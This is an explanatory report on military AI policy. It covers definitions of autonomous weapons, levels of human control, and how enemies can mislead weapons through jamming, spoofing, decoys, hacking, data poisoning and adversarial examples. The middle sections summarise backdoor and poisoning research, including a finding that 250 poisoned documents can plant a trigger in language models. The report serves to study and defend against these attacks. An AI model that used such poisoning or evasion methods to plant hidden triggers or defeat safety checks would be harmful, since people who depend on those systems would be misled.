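# Enemy manipulation as a reason for human control in military AI policy

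## Autonomous weapons, human control and the documents that govern them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and since 2014 governments have discussed at the United Nations whether to restrict other kinds. Much of the argument is about how much human control people must keep and when they must exercise it. This report uses "human control" as a general term for human judgment over force. One reason governments give for keeping it is that an enemy can interfere with a machine, for example by hacking it, jamming its signals or feeding its sensors false data. That reason appears in military orders, alliance principles and UN texts, which differ a good deal in what they require.

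### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, though the main candidates overlap. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its definition is very similar, but it adds "identify" to "select" and "engage" and specifies that a weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

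*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how these weapons select targets. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals, and it strikes when a reading fits a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. An enemy who can fake a match or prevent a real one gains some influence over the target, timing and location of the strike.

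An autonomous weapon doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because, like other autonomous weapons, they strike whatever sets off their sensors. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, so the two bodies apply almost the same definition to different sets of weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the US directive, the operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", which means a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not every tank of a given model. For example, an officer who sends a missile at four particular tanks on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends it to look for any tank of the same model, the missile selects the target.

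A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The category even includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile, and the same hardware could fit the definition well over open sea but poorly over a crowded harbour.

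A warship's close-in missile defence is autonomous. Once the crew switches it on, its radar picks up fast objects heading for the ship, a computer checks their speed and course against a profile, and the gun fires within seconds unless someone stops it. The Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It exempts such systems from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, as long as they defend a crewed platform or a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people.

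A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area before diving on a target, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a vehicle on its video feed, and autonomous if the operator sends it to search an area and strike whatever emits a certain radar signal. Some designs could offer both modes, and the directive puts those through the approval process for autonomous weapons.

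A remotely piloted drone is usually a clear case of a weapon that is not autonomous. A person steers it, chooses the target and fires, even if from another continent. An autopilot doesn't make the drone autonomous, because the ICRC and the Department of Defense both look at who selects the target. But if the drone carries software that takes over target selection when the radio link fails, it has an autonomous mode, even if its owners hope never to use it.

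Some analysts think this approach has the wrong focus. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The ICRC's paper, by contrast, excludes decision-support tools, the software that helps people choose targets. This difference matters for enemy manipulation because false data can distort such software's recommendations as easily as it can misdirect a munition. The operator of a weapon classed as semi-autonomous may therefore select a target based on a corrupted recommendation.

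### Where human control can sit

People can control a weapon at three points. They can approve each strike before it happens, which is known as having a human "in the loop". They can supervise a weapon that fires by itself and abort when something goes wrong, which puts the human "on the loop". Or they can limit beforehand what the weapon may attack, over what area and for how long.

The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. The match is slightly inexact, because an operator who selects a formation of tanks authorizes several strikes with one decision and may be unable to reverse it once the missiles are in the air. Requiring a person to approve each engagement is stricter. That person must be able to see the target, or some representation of it, shortly before impact, which also requires a working communications link if the weapon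 is far from its operator.

Supervision relies less on the communications link and more on how quickly the supervisor reacts. Under the US directive, an operator-supervised weapon must let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That gives the supervisor time to prevent the worst outcome, though perhaps not the first wrong shot. In missile defence, the supervisor has only seconds to react. Even so, the ICRC reports that human operators who can intervene now supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the obvious exception.

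Limits set beforehand work even without a communications link. The GGE's draft lists limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack warship radars within a stretch of sea closed to civilian traffic, and sets it to self-destruct after thirty minutes. Nobody approves or watches the strike, but the commander has already ruled out most of the ways it could go wrong. The Department of Defense similarly requires its own weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break off or request further input from an operator.

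A weapon controlled only by limits set in advance is usually called "human out of the loop", which is somewhat misleading because a person has still decided where and when to use it and against what. How much control that decision gives depends on how tight the limits are. The ICRC reasons that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. That is feasible for a weapon active for half an hour over empty water, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for one active over a city for a week.

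In practice the three overlap. For example, a warship's crew might turn on its missile defence only when they expect an attack, restrict it to fast incoming objects, and keep a sailor at the console.

### Rival phrases for human control

Governments that accept the need for some human role disagree about what to call it, and the wording affects which of these arrangements would be enough.

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and rejects any fixed level of judgment for every context. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions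 about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Limits set in advance could alone satisfy that. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Human Rights Watch (2023), reviewing the directive on its release, objected that neither the 2023 edition nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. This seems a fair reading of the text, although for weapons that go to senior review, the directive does name the officials who must verify that the design allows such judgment.

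States that want firmer limits use the phrase "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states advocated it in a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. "Control" suggests a continuing hold over the weapon or its effects, whereas "judgment" could be over by the time of launch. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and much depends on how each state defines the phrase.

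British policy uses both kinds of wording. According to The Cove, Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI from November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy uses "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles on the responsible use of AI, from October 2021 and revised in July 2024, use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

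The GGE's December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement" from the US directive with "control" from the joint statement, and qualifies both with the flexible adjective "context-appropriate". Delegations could accept the wording provisionally, on the stated understanding that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does.

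### The law of war that every weapon must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, whichever phrase a government prefers. The GGE's draft affirms this and adds that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander charged with an unlawful attack therefore cannot use blaming the software as a defence.

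The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military by nature. Others become military through use. A house from which soldiers are firing is a lawful target, and generally stops being one when they leave for good. The ICRC argues that generalised target profiles suit warships far better than such houses, whose status depends on cues that vary with the situation. People are even harder to profile, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once.

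Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage are different in kind, and both can change by the minute. Attacking a tank on an empty road may be lawful at noon but unlawful five minutes later, when a bus has pulled up beside it. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to weigh harm against advantage when activating it, before the circumstances of the attack exist.

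The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must verify that the target is military, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend bears most directly on the design of human control, since nobody can suspend an attack without a way to reach the weapon. The ICRC holds that users must also account for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

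Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires its parties to determine before any fighting starts whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed services acquire or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

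### The instruments and their legal force

IHL binds states, but most documents that deal specifically with autonomous weapons do not. A government's internal order binds its own staff, and the government can change it. A political commitment is a public promise between states without legal obligation. Examples are the texts from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI and the Political Declaration that the US State Department issued in 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A consensus report records wording that no participating state blocked, and in the CCW any of the 128 parties could have blocked it. Advice from the ICRC or the UN's disarmament research institute binds nobody, though it can influence how others interpret the law.

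| Instrument | Date | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | US Secretary of Defense | Internal order |
| Directive 3000.09 | First issued November 2012; this edition January 2023 | US Department of Defense | Internal order |
| Joint Service Publication 936 | Version 1.1, November 2024 | UK Ministry of Defence | Internal order |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | June 2026 | US White House | Internal order |
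| Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence | October 2021, revised July 2024 | NATO | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | November 2023 | US State Department, with endorsing states | Political commitment |
| Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems | 2019 | GGE, in the final report of the CCW parties' meeting | Consensus report |
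| Rolling text | December 2025 | GGE on LAWS | Draft with provisional consensus only |
| Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems | May 2021 | ICRC | Advice |
| Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law | October 2025, since updated | ICRC | Advice |

A treaty could change this, but in November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed only to more talks and left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

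An internal order can have more practical effect than a consensus report, because it lets named officials refuse to approve a weapon. It is also easier to relax. Under Directive 3000.09, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice of any waiver and of any change to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so the January 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

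## How an enemy can mislead an automated weapon, and why cybersecurity does not cover it

An enemy can make an automated weapon go wrong in at least six ways: jamming, spoofing, decoys, hacking, data poisoning and adversarial examples. Only hacking always involves breaking into a computer. The other five can succeed even when the weapon's own software and networks are perfectly secure, so a policy that relies only on cybersecurity does not cover many of these methods.

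### Six kinds of interference

Jamming drowns out a signal. The attacker needs a transmitter that is powerful or close enough, and some idea of the frequency, but doesn't need to know anything about the weapon's software. Common targets are control links, radar seekers and satellite navigation, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A munition that loses satellite navigation may fall back on its own motion sensors, whose errors build up over time, and miss the target. Because a lost signal is fairly easy to detect, designers can at least program the weapon to break off the attack.

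Spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver keeps working. The attacker sends false data in the format the receiver expects, and again needs no access to the weapon. False satellite signals, for example, can make a munition miscalculate its own position, which weakens any geographical limits set in advance. A commander might confine a loitering munition to a closed stretch of sea. The boundary is a list of coordinates, so a spoofed munition could cross it and attack shipping outside while its computer still placed it inside.

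A decoy is an object that fits the weapon's target profile, such as a dummy launcher that gives off the right heat or radar reflection. An enemy needs only a rough idea of what the weapon's sensors measure. The weapon's software finds a match and the weapon strikes, without any malfunction. This usually wastes a munition, but whoever places the decoy also chooses where the munition explodes, which could be beside an occupied house.

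Hacking is unauthorised access to a computer, whether in the weapon, its ground station or a supplier's office. The attacker has to get in through a network, an insider or captured equipment, and could then change the target profile, erase the geographical limits, alter images before the recognition software processes them, or shut the weapon down.

Data poisoning happens before the weapon reaches the battlefield. A model that recognises vehicles learns from large numbers of labelled pictures, and an attacker who can add altered ones can change what it learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes its output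 for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes it misclassify anything that carries a particular trigger, such as a small patch, but leaves its performance otherwise normal. A weapon with a backdoor could therefore pass every acceptance trial and still fail to recognise a tank with the trigger painted on its turret.

To poison a model, an attacker needs influence over its training data. Hacking a server is one way to get it, but the attacker might also bribe a labelling contractor, or stage scenes for reconnaissance drones if the other side retrains its models on the footage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar case in industry, where operators retrain their attack detectors on data collected while the plant is running. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to miss a real attack later.

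An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output, although a person would still recognise the object. Such alterations can work because the boundaries a model learns between categories such as "truck" and "tank" only loosely match human perception. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes push an image across a boundary. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute model and try the same changes on the original, which often works. On a battlefield the attacker can seldom edit the camera's pixels, but can paint or cover vehicles and buildings so that the weapon fails to detect a target or mislabels it. Ordinary camouflage and decoys are meant to deceive people too, whereas an adversarial pattern may change the model's output even when a soldier can still recognise the object.

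### How well the attacks work in the field

Much of the recent field evidence for the older methods comes from Ukraine. Both armies there have put out inflatable and wooden dummies to draw fire, and jamming satellite navigation has sent guided shells and bombs off course. This shows that crude interference works against modern weapons. It is weaker evidence that machine perception can be fooled, because human crews and planners chose many of the dummies as targets, and a shell that steers by satellite coordinates has no recognition software to fool.

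Adversarial examples are much less well documented outside the laboratory. One of the more detailed public tests is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation RAND. The scenario was an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from surveillance software. The researchers first attacked a small image classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. With full knowledge of the model, their attack cut that to 8%. Without its design or training data, using a substitute model they had trained themselves, they cut it to 18%. Keeping the software secret therefore gave only limited protection, at least for a simple model and tiny pictures.

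The researchers then drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns on or near the vehicle. They ran three detection models, each trained on a different set of overhead images. In a digital version of the attack, with the patterns pasted into stored images, detection fell almost to zero for all three. At low altitude, the printed patterns made the models mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers had designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the models, so a real enemy would probably have had less success.

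Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field. They calculate that a moving vehicle whose pattern hid it in 99% of video frames would still show up about once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which seems generous to the defender, since neighbouring frames show the same pattern from nearly the same angle.

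Cruder methods sometimes worked better. In a test on software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated adversarial attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Criminals also seem to prefer crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than adding calculated patterns.

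The RAND study is good evidence that hiding a vehicle from high overhead is difficult, but much weaker evidence about weapons that attack by themselves. The researchers tested only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for future work. Decoys matter because they could cause a false match, the error that makes a weapon strike the wrong thing. A munition also flies toward its target, and at the end of its dive it comes within the range at which the printed patterns worked. Whether the patterns would take effect too late to help the enemy depends on when the munition commits to a target and whether it can still break off the attack.

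Combining several kinds of sensor, one of the remedies RAND proposed, now looks less dependable. Zhang and colleagues recommended it because a pattern printed to fool a camera will not fool a radar. But Vassilev and colleagues report that models trained on several kinds of data together are not necessarily harder to mislead. An attack on one kind of input can compromise the whole model, and researchers have built attacks that work on several kinds at once. These findings concern jointly trained models, so they do not directly refute a design that compares separate detectors. Sensor fusion can also fail without an enemy. The RAND researchers give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time.

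How well these attacks would work against fielded military systems is still largely guesswork. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledges in *SABER*, a programme description, that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and that the security risks "remain largely unknown". To learn more, the programme pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), it runs for 24 months with four main stages and experiments.

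DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes exercises that each last at least seven days. The organisers vary how much the attackers know about the system, from full access to very little. The attackers may use printed patterns, electronic warfare and hacking, and have to consider several sensors at once. DARPA will judge them by how far they degrade both the machine and the decisions of a human on the loop, which is useful because most laboratory studies measure only the model's errors.

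The public may wait a while for results from DARPA's SABER programme, and may never see all of them. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced its two-year, $4 million SABER contract only in May 2026. DARPA runs the programme at Secret level and reviews anything participants want to publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.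 For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning did not get harder as datasets grew in this experiment, although earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would require more poisoned documents in a larger dataset.

This result does not transfer easily to weapons. Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and when Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor and then continued training on clean text, its effect slowly weakened. Target-recognition models also probably learn from smaller, curated sets of images, which an outsider cannot alter by posting on the web. The result applies more directly to planning and intelligence software built on language models. Still, it weakens the assumption that enough clean data will cancel out a few bad items.

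### A wrong strike with no break-in

Suppose a loitering munition is hunting mobile air-defence launchers over farmland. Its software has a valid digital signature, its data link is strongly encrypted, and no unauthorised person has ever had access to it. The enemy parks a dummy launcher in a farmyard and heats it where a real launcher would be warm. The munition's camera records the scene accurately, the recognition model returns a confident match, and the munition dives. The enemy never broke into the system, so investigators who later search the logs find no intrusion.

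An intruder could have caused the same strike on the farmyard by loading a false target profile the night before. Better access controls would have prevented that, but they would not have stopped the model from mistaking a dummy for a launcher. To deal with that error, the munition's developers need to know how often it happens, at what distances and with which sensors, and the only good way to find out is in test flights against dummies.

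Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers and detects the ones who get in. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and much of it concerns inputs that reach a system through its own sensors, without anyone breaking in. Such inputs can also mislead weapons that don't use machine learning. A warm dummy, for example, could fool an old heat-seeking missile.

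The two fields overlap, since a hacker can deliver an adversarial input. DARPA's SABER program classifies an attack by its effect on the AI rather than by how it is delivered. Breaking into a camera to corrupt its images counts as an AI attack, and so does putting up a printed pattern where the camera will see it. An attack on the other side's command network doesn't count, however much damage it might do.

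Vassilev and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. They leave attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and sort attacks on the models themselves along several dimensions:

- **Stage:** the attacker may interfere during training or after deployment.
- **Goal:** the attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, or extract private information from it.
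- **Capability:** this ranges from control of the training data or source code to the mere ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs.
- **Knowledge:** in a "white-box" attack the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a "black-box" attack little or nothing.

NIST did not design the scheme for weapons, but the six kinds of interference fit it roughly as follows.

| Interference | What the attacker must reach | Break-in needed? | Place in NIST's taxonomy |
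|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The radio spectrum around a receiver | No | Outside it |
| Spoofing | The same, with knowledge of the signal's format | No | Outside it, unless the false signal exploits a learned model |
| Decoys | Ground that the weapon will search | No | Evasion after deployment, on a loose reading |
| Hacking | A computer, network or insider | Yes | Left to traditional cybersecurity |
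| Data poisoning | Training data, or someone who supplies it | Sometimes | Poisoning during training |
| Adversarial examples | Objects in the sensor's view, and ideally knowledge of the model | Not for physical objects | Evasion after deployment |

The entry for decoys is debatable. Evasion in the technical literature usually means a calculated alteration, but Vassilev and colleagues also count cases where people wore masks or wigs to get past a face-recognition service, which is fairly similar to using a dummy launcher.

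The two fields use the word "integrity" differently, which can cause confusion. In ordinary security practice, it means that nobody has improperly altered the software or data. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives, including a sticker on a road sign. The munition over the farmyard suffers an integrity violation in their sense, even though it passes an ordinary integrity check. An official who reads the word in a policy document could easily certify the wrong kind of integrity.

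American law has a similar problem. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note that much of the main federal anti-hacking statute depends on unauthorised access, which many attacks on AI systems do not require. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, came out of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford.

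### When policy files everything under cybersecurity

Policy writing often blurs this line. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center described pieces of tape on a stop sign as a means of "cyberattacks". The UN talks' guiding principles from the same year place "hacking or data spoofing" under cybersecurity. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) introduced the new SABER programme as research into "enemy cyber attack", although the programme's methods include printed patterns. The usage is understandable, since all of these are attacks on computerised systems, and the Belfer report shows a clear understanding of how the tape works. But in an official document, the label helps determine who deals with the problem and what they do about it.

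Treating enemy deception as a cybersecurity problem can give the risk to the wrong office. A cybersecurity team knows how to monitor networks, control access and respond to intrusions. Musser and colleagues warn that assessing AI vulnerabilities takes different expertise, and advise organisations not to reassign existing security teams to it without more training and resources. For a weapon, the relevant knowledge may not be in a computing department. People who know what dummies the enemy builds, and how its vehicles look through a given seeker, are more likely to work in intelligence, in electronic warfare or at a test range. If an order makes the cyber office responsible for "spoofing", that office may strengthen password security but never ask for a dummy launcher to test the weapon against.

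A merged label also makes it easier to substitute security accreditation, the formal approval that a system meets its security controls, for adversarial testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends adding attacks on the AI component to traditional cybersecurity testing, which implies that the traditional tests do not include them. Accreditation already exists, but SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in 2025 that there was no well-developed capability for assessing the vulnerabilities of AI-enabled battlefield systems in operation, according to DARPA. A project manager who must show that someone has dealt with enemy interference can therefore produce a security certificate fairly easily, but would struggle to arrange adversarial testing.

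Engineers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the code and sending out an update. But Musser and colleagues point out that correcting an AI model may require expensive retraining, may reduce its performance on normal inputs, and may not be feasible at all. They expect some organisations to keep using systems with known weaknesses and to limit the consequences in other ways.

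Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic and say that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once the attack has been detected. Their radar experiment supports this. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut the detection model's precision score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. The two views are compatible, because the enemy can design a new pattern after the model is retrained against the old one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that looked good until someone attacked them seriously. One group of researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 defences. Methods that have held up better, such as training on adversarial examples, usually reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

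Updates also depend on somebody noticing the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing the software takes hours, but that detection may take any length of time and depends partly on luck. A weapon that has flown past a hidden tank leaves no obvious sign of its mistake. A strike on a dummy is easier to discover if someone inspects the site, but people nearby may already have been hurt or killed.

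### The case for extending cyber processes to AI

Participants in the CSET and Stanford workshop agreed that AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary ones, but didn't think the differences were large enough to justify separate processes. Musser and colleagues suggest that the existing catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the system for scoring their severity, and the procedures researchers use to disclose them to vendors are probably broad enough to cover many AI flaws, and recommend trying to extend these first. A new bureaucracy would take years to set up, and its staff would have to relearn much of what security teams already know about reporting and responding to incidents.

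In practice, hacking may be the bigger danger. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker who already has access to a system will often find a cyberattack on its AI easier than a mathematical one, and the adversarial attacks in academic papers may fail in real situations. The National Academies similarly call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. RAND's experiments also support this view, since the digital attacks, which would require access to the defender's network, were highly effective and the printed ones had little effect.

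*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that an organisation can keep the risk tolerable through the design of the larger system and its procedures, even if the model itself remains easy to fool. Applied to weapons, this approach might mean restricting a munition to places where any false match would send it into empty sea. This is sensible and resembles what careful commanders already do. It works less well where civilians and military targets are close together, and a limit on location helps only if the enemy can't spoof the munition's navigation.

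The argument about practicality applies only if the attacker already has cyber access. A criminal who wants to defeat a bank's software may well get that access. An army in the field may not have access to the other side's munitions, but it always controls what its own vehicles look like and where it puts its dummies. For autonomous weapons, then, the inputs that need no break-in are often the easiest for the enemy to supply, even if calculated patterns turn out to be less worthwhile than plywood decoys with heaters.

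The workshop's case for shared processes is more persuasive, but it concerns how organisations record, report and manage vulnerabilities, and does not show that an existing security test will find them. Musser and colleagues adopt a definition of a vulnerability as a condition that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. That could cover the farmyard strike, but the cyber process would have a violation to record only if somebody had first written a policy on how often the munition may mistake a dummy for a launcher.

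NIST's later guidance is close to this middle position. Vassilev and colleagues argue that securing AI will take both defences from adversarial machine learning and good cybersecurity practice, and that how the two fit together still has to be worked out. They also argue that adversarial testing is worth doing even though it can't guarantee safety, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder. A defence ministry could reasonably leave access control, supplier checks and incident reports with its cyber office, as long as another body is responsible for testing the weapon's sensors with dummies, altered objects and false signals.

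## The argument from enemy manipulation to human control

The fact that an enemy can deceive a weapon does not by itself show that a person should control it. That conclusion also depends on what tests can establish, what people can notice and what control costs. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Enemies will try to manipulate autonomous weapons.
2. When they succeed, the weapons may carry out strikes that nobody on the side using them intended.
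3. Nobody can show before use that a weapon is robust enough against such attempts.
4. Human control would prevent these strikes or limit the damage.
5. The military cost of that control is acceptable.
6. Therefore, militaries must keep autonomous weapons under human control.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Scharre, who had earlier played a leading role in Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes that autonomous weapons work properly and lawfully most of the time, and asks what happens when they fail. He lists enemy manipulation as one cause of failure, alongside software faults and unexpected surroundings.

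### What enemies want and what they could cause

Few people would deny that enemies will try to manipulate military AI. Besides hacking and spoofing, Scharre describes "behavioral hacking", exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. The heated dummy launcher in the farmyard is an example.

It is less clear what enemies will try to achieve. Most armies mainly want to avoid being hit, so a lot of manipulation will aim to make weapons miss. A munition that flies past a hidden tank has failed, but it hasn't carried out an unintended strike. The argument depends on cases where the enemy redirects a weapon or a misled weapon happens to hit something else. Scharre thinks enemies would have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against the side that launched them. Enemies might also gain from a strike on civilians that they could publicise.

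The harm that would result varies enormously between weapons. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's payload, ammunition, speed and reach, and on how long the correction takes. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy loitering munition can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. A false signal would be much more likely to attract the Harpy, though either weapon can hit only one target. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

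CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from the Cold War, is at the other extreme. It listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, rates its risk of unintended engagement as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Americans would probably have lost only a torpedo to an enemy decoy. The second premise is therefore true of some autonomous weapons and nearly false of others.

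### What tests can show beforehand

Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000. Scharre points out that officials might consider this fairly safe, but it would mean hundreds of attacks on friendly aircraft in a campaign with millions of encounters. The error rate is even less informative when an enemy can manipulate the weapon, because it is an average over encounters the testers arranged. An enemy who discovers a situation that causes the error can try to recreate it every day. According to a Defense One article (2015), testers can harden a system only against known risks.

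Some weapons might still pass. The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm a failure could cause, so a mine in the deep ocean needs less than a drone over a city. The evidence is also thin on both sides, since DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated attacks on military AI in operational settings. The third premise is most plausible as a claim that militaries don't yet have the evidence to rule out successful manipulation of weapons that could do serious harm.

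### What a supervisor can notice

Whether human control would help depends largely on what the person can see. Suppose the supervisor of the munition over the farmyard sees only what it sends back. If the enemy has built a convincing dummy launcher, the supervisor will probably see a launcher too and let the strike go ahead. The supervisor would do better against an adversarial pattern, provided that the screen shows the camera image and not just a symbol marked "launcher". If the enemy has spoofed the munition's navigation, the image will be genuine but the map beside it will be wrong, and the supervisor may not notice because fields look alike.

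People do sometimes reject a false feed without any other data. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. Scharre takes this as evidence that people can use context in a way that machines cannot. But nobody had designed the 1983 alarm to convince Petrov. An enemy who forges data can choose something plausible, such as a launcher in a place where intelligence officers already expect one. Petrov's case is therefore better evidence that people can catch accidents than that they can catch deception.

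A supervisor with an independent source of information is much better placed to detect manipulation. Scharre recounts an American attack on a radar in Serbia in April 1999, in which the crew of an F-15E used a weapon's infrared camera to steer it towards coordinates from their operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The camera exposed an error in the coordinates, and it would also have exposed false coordinates planted by a hacker, but not a dummy radar. A source helps only if the enemy's trick doesn't affect it, so to identify a heated dummy the supervisor might need a scout's report rather than a second heat sensor.

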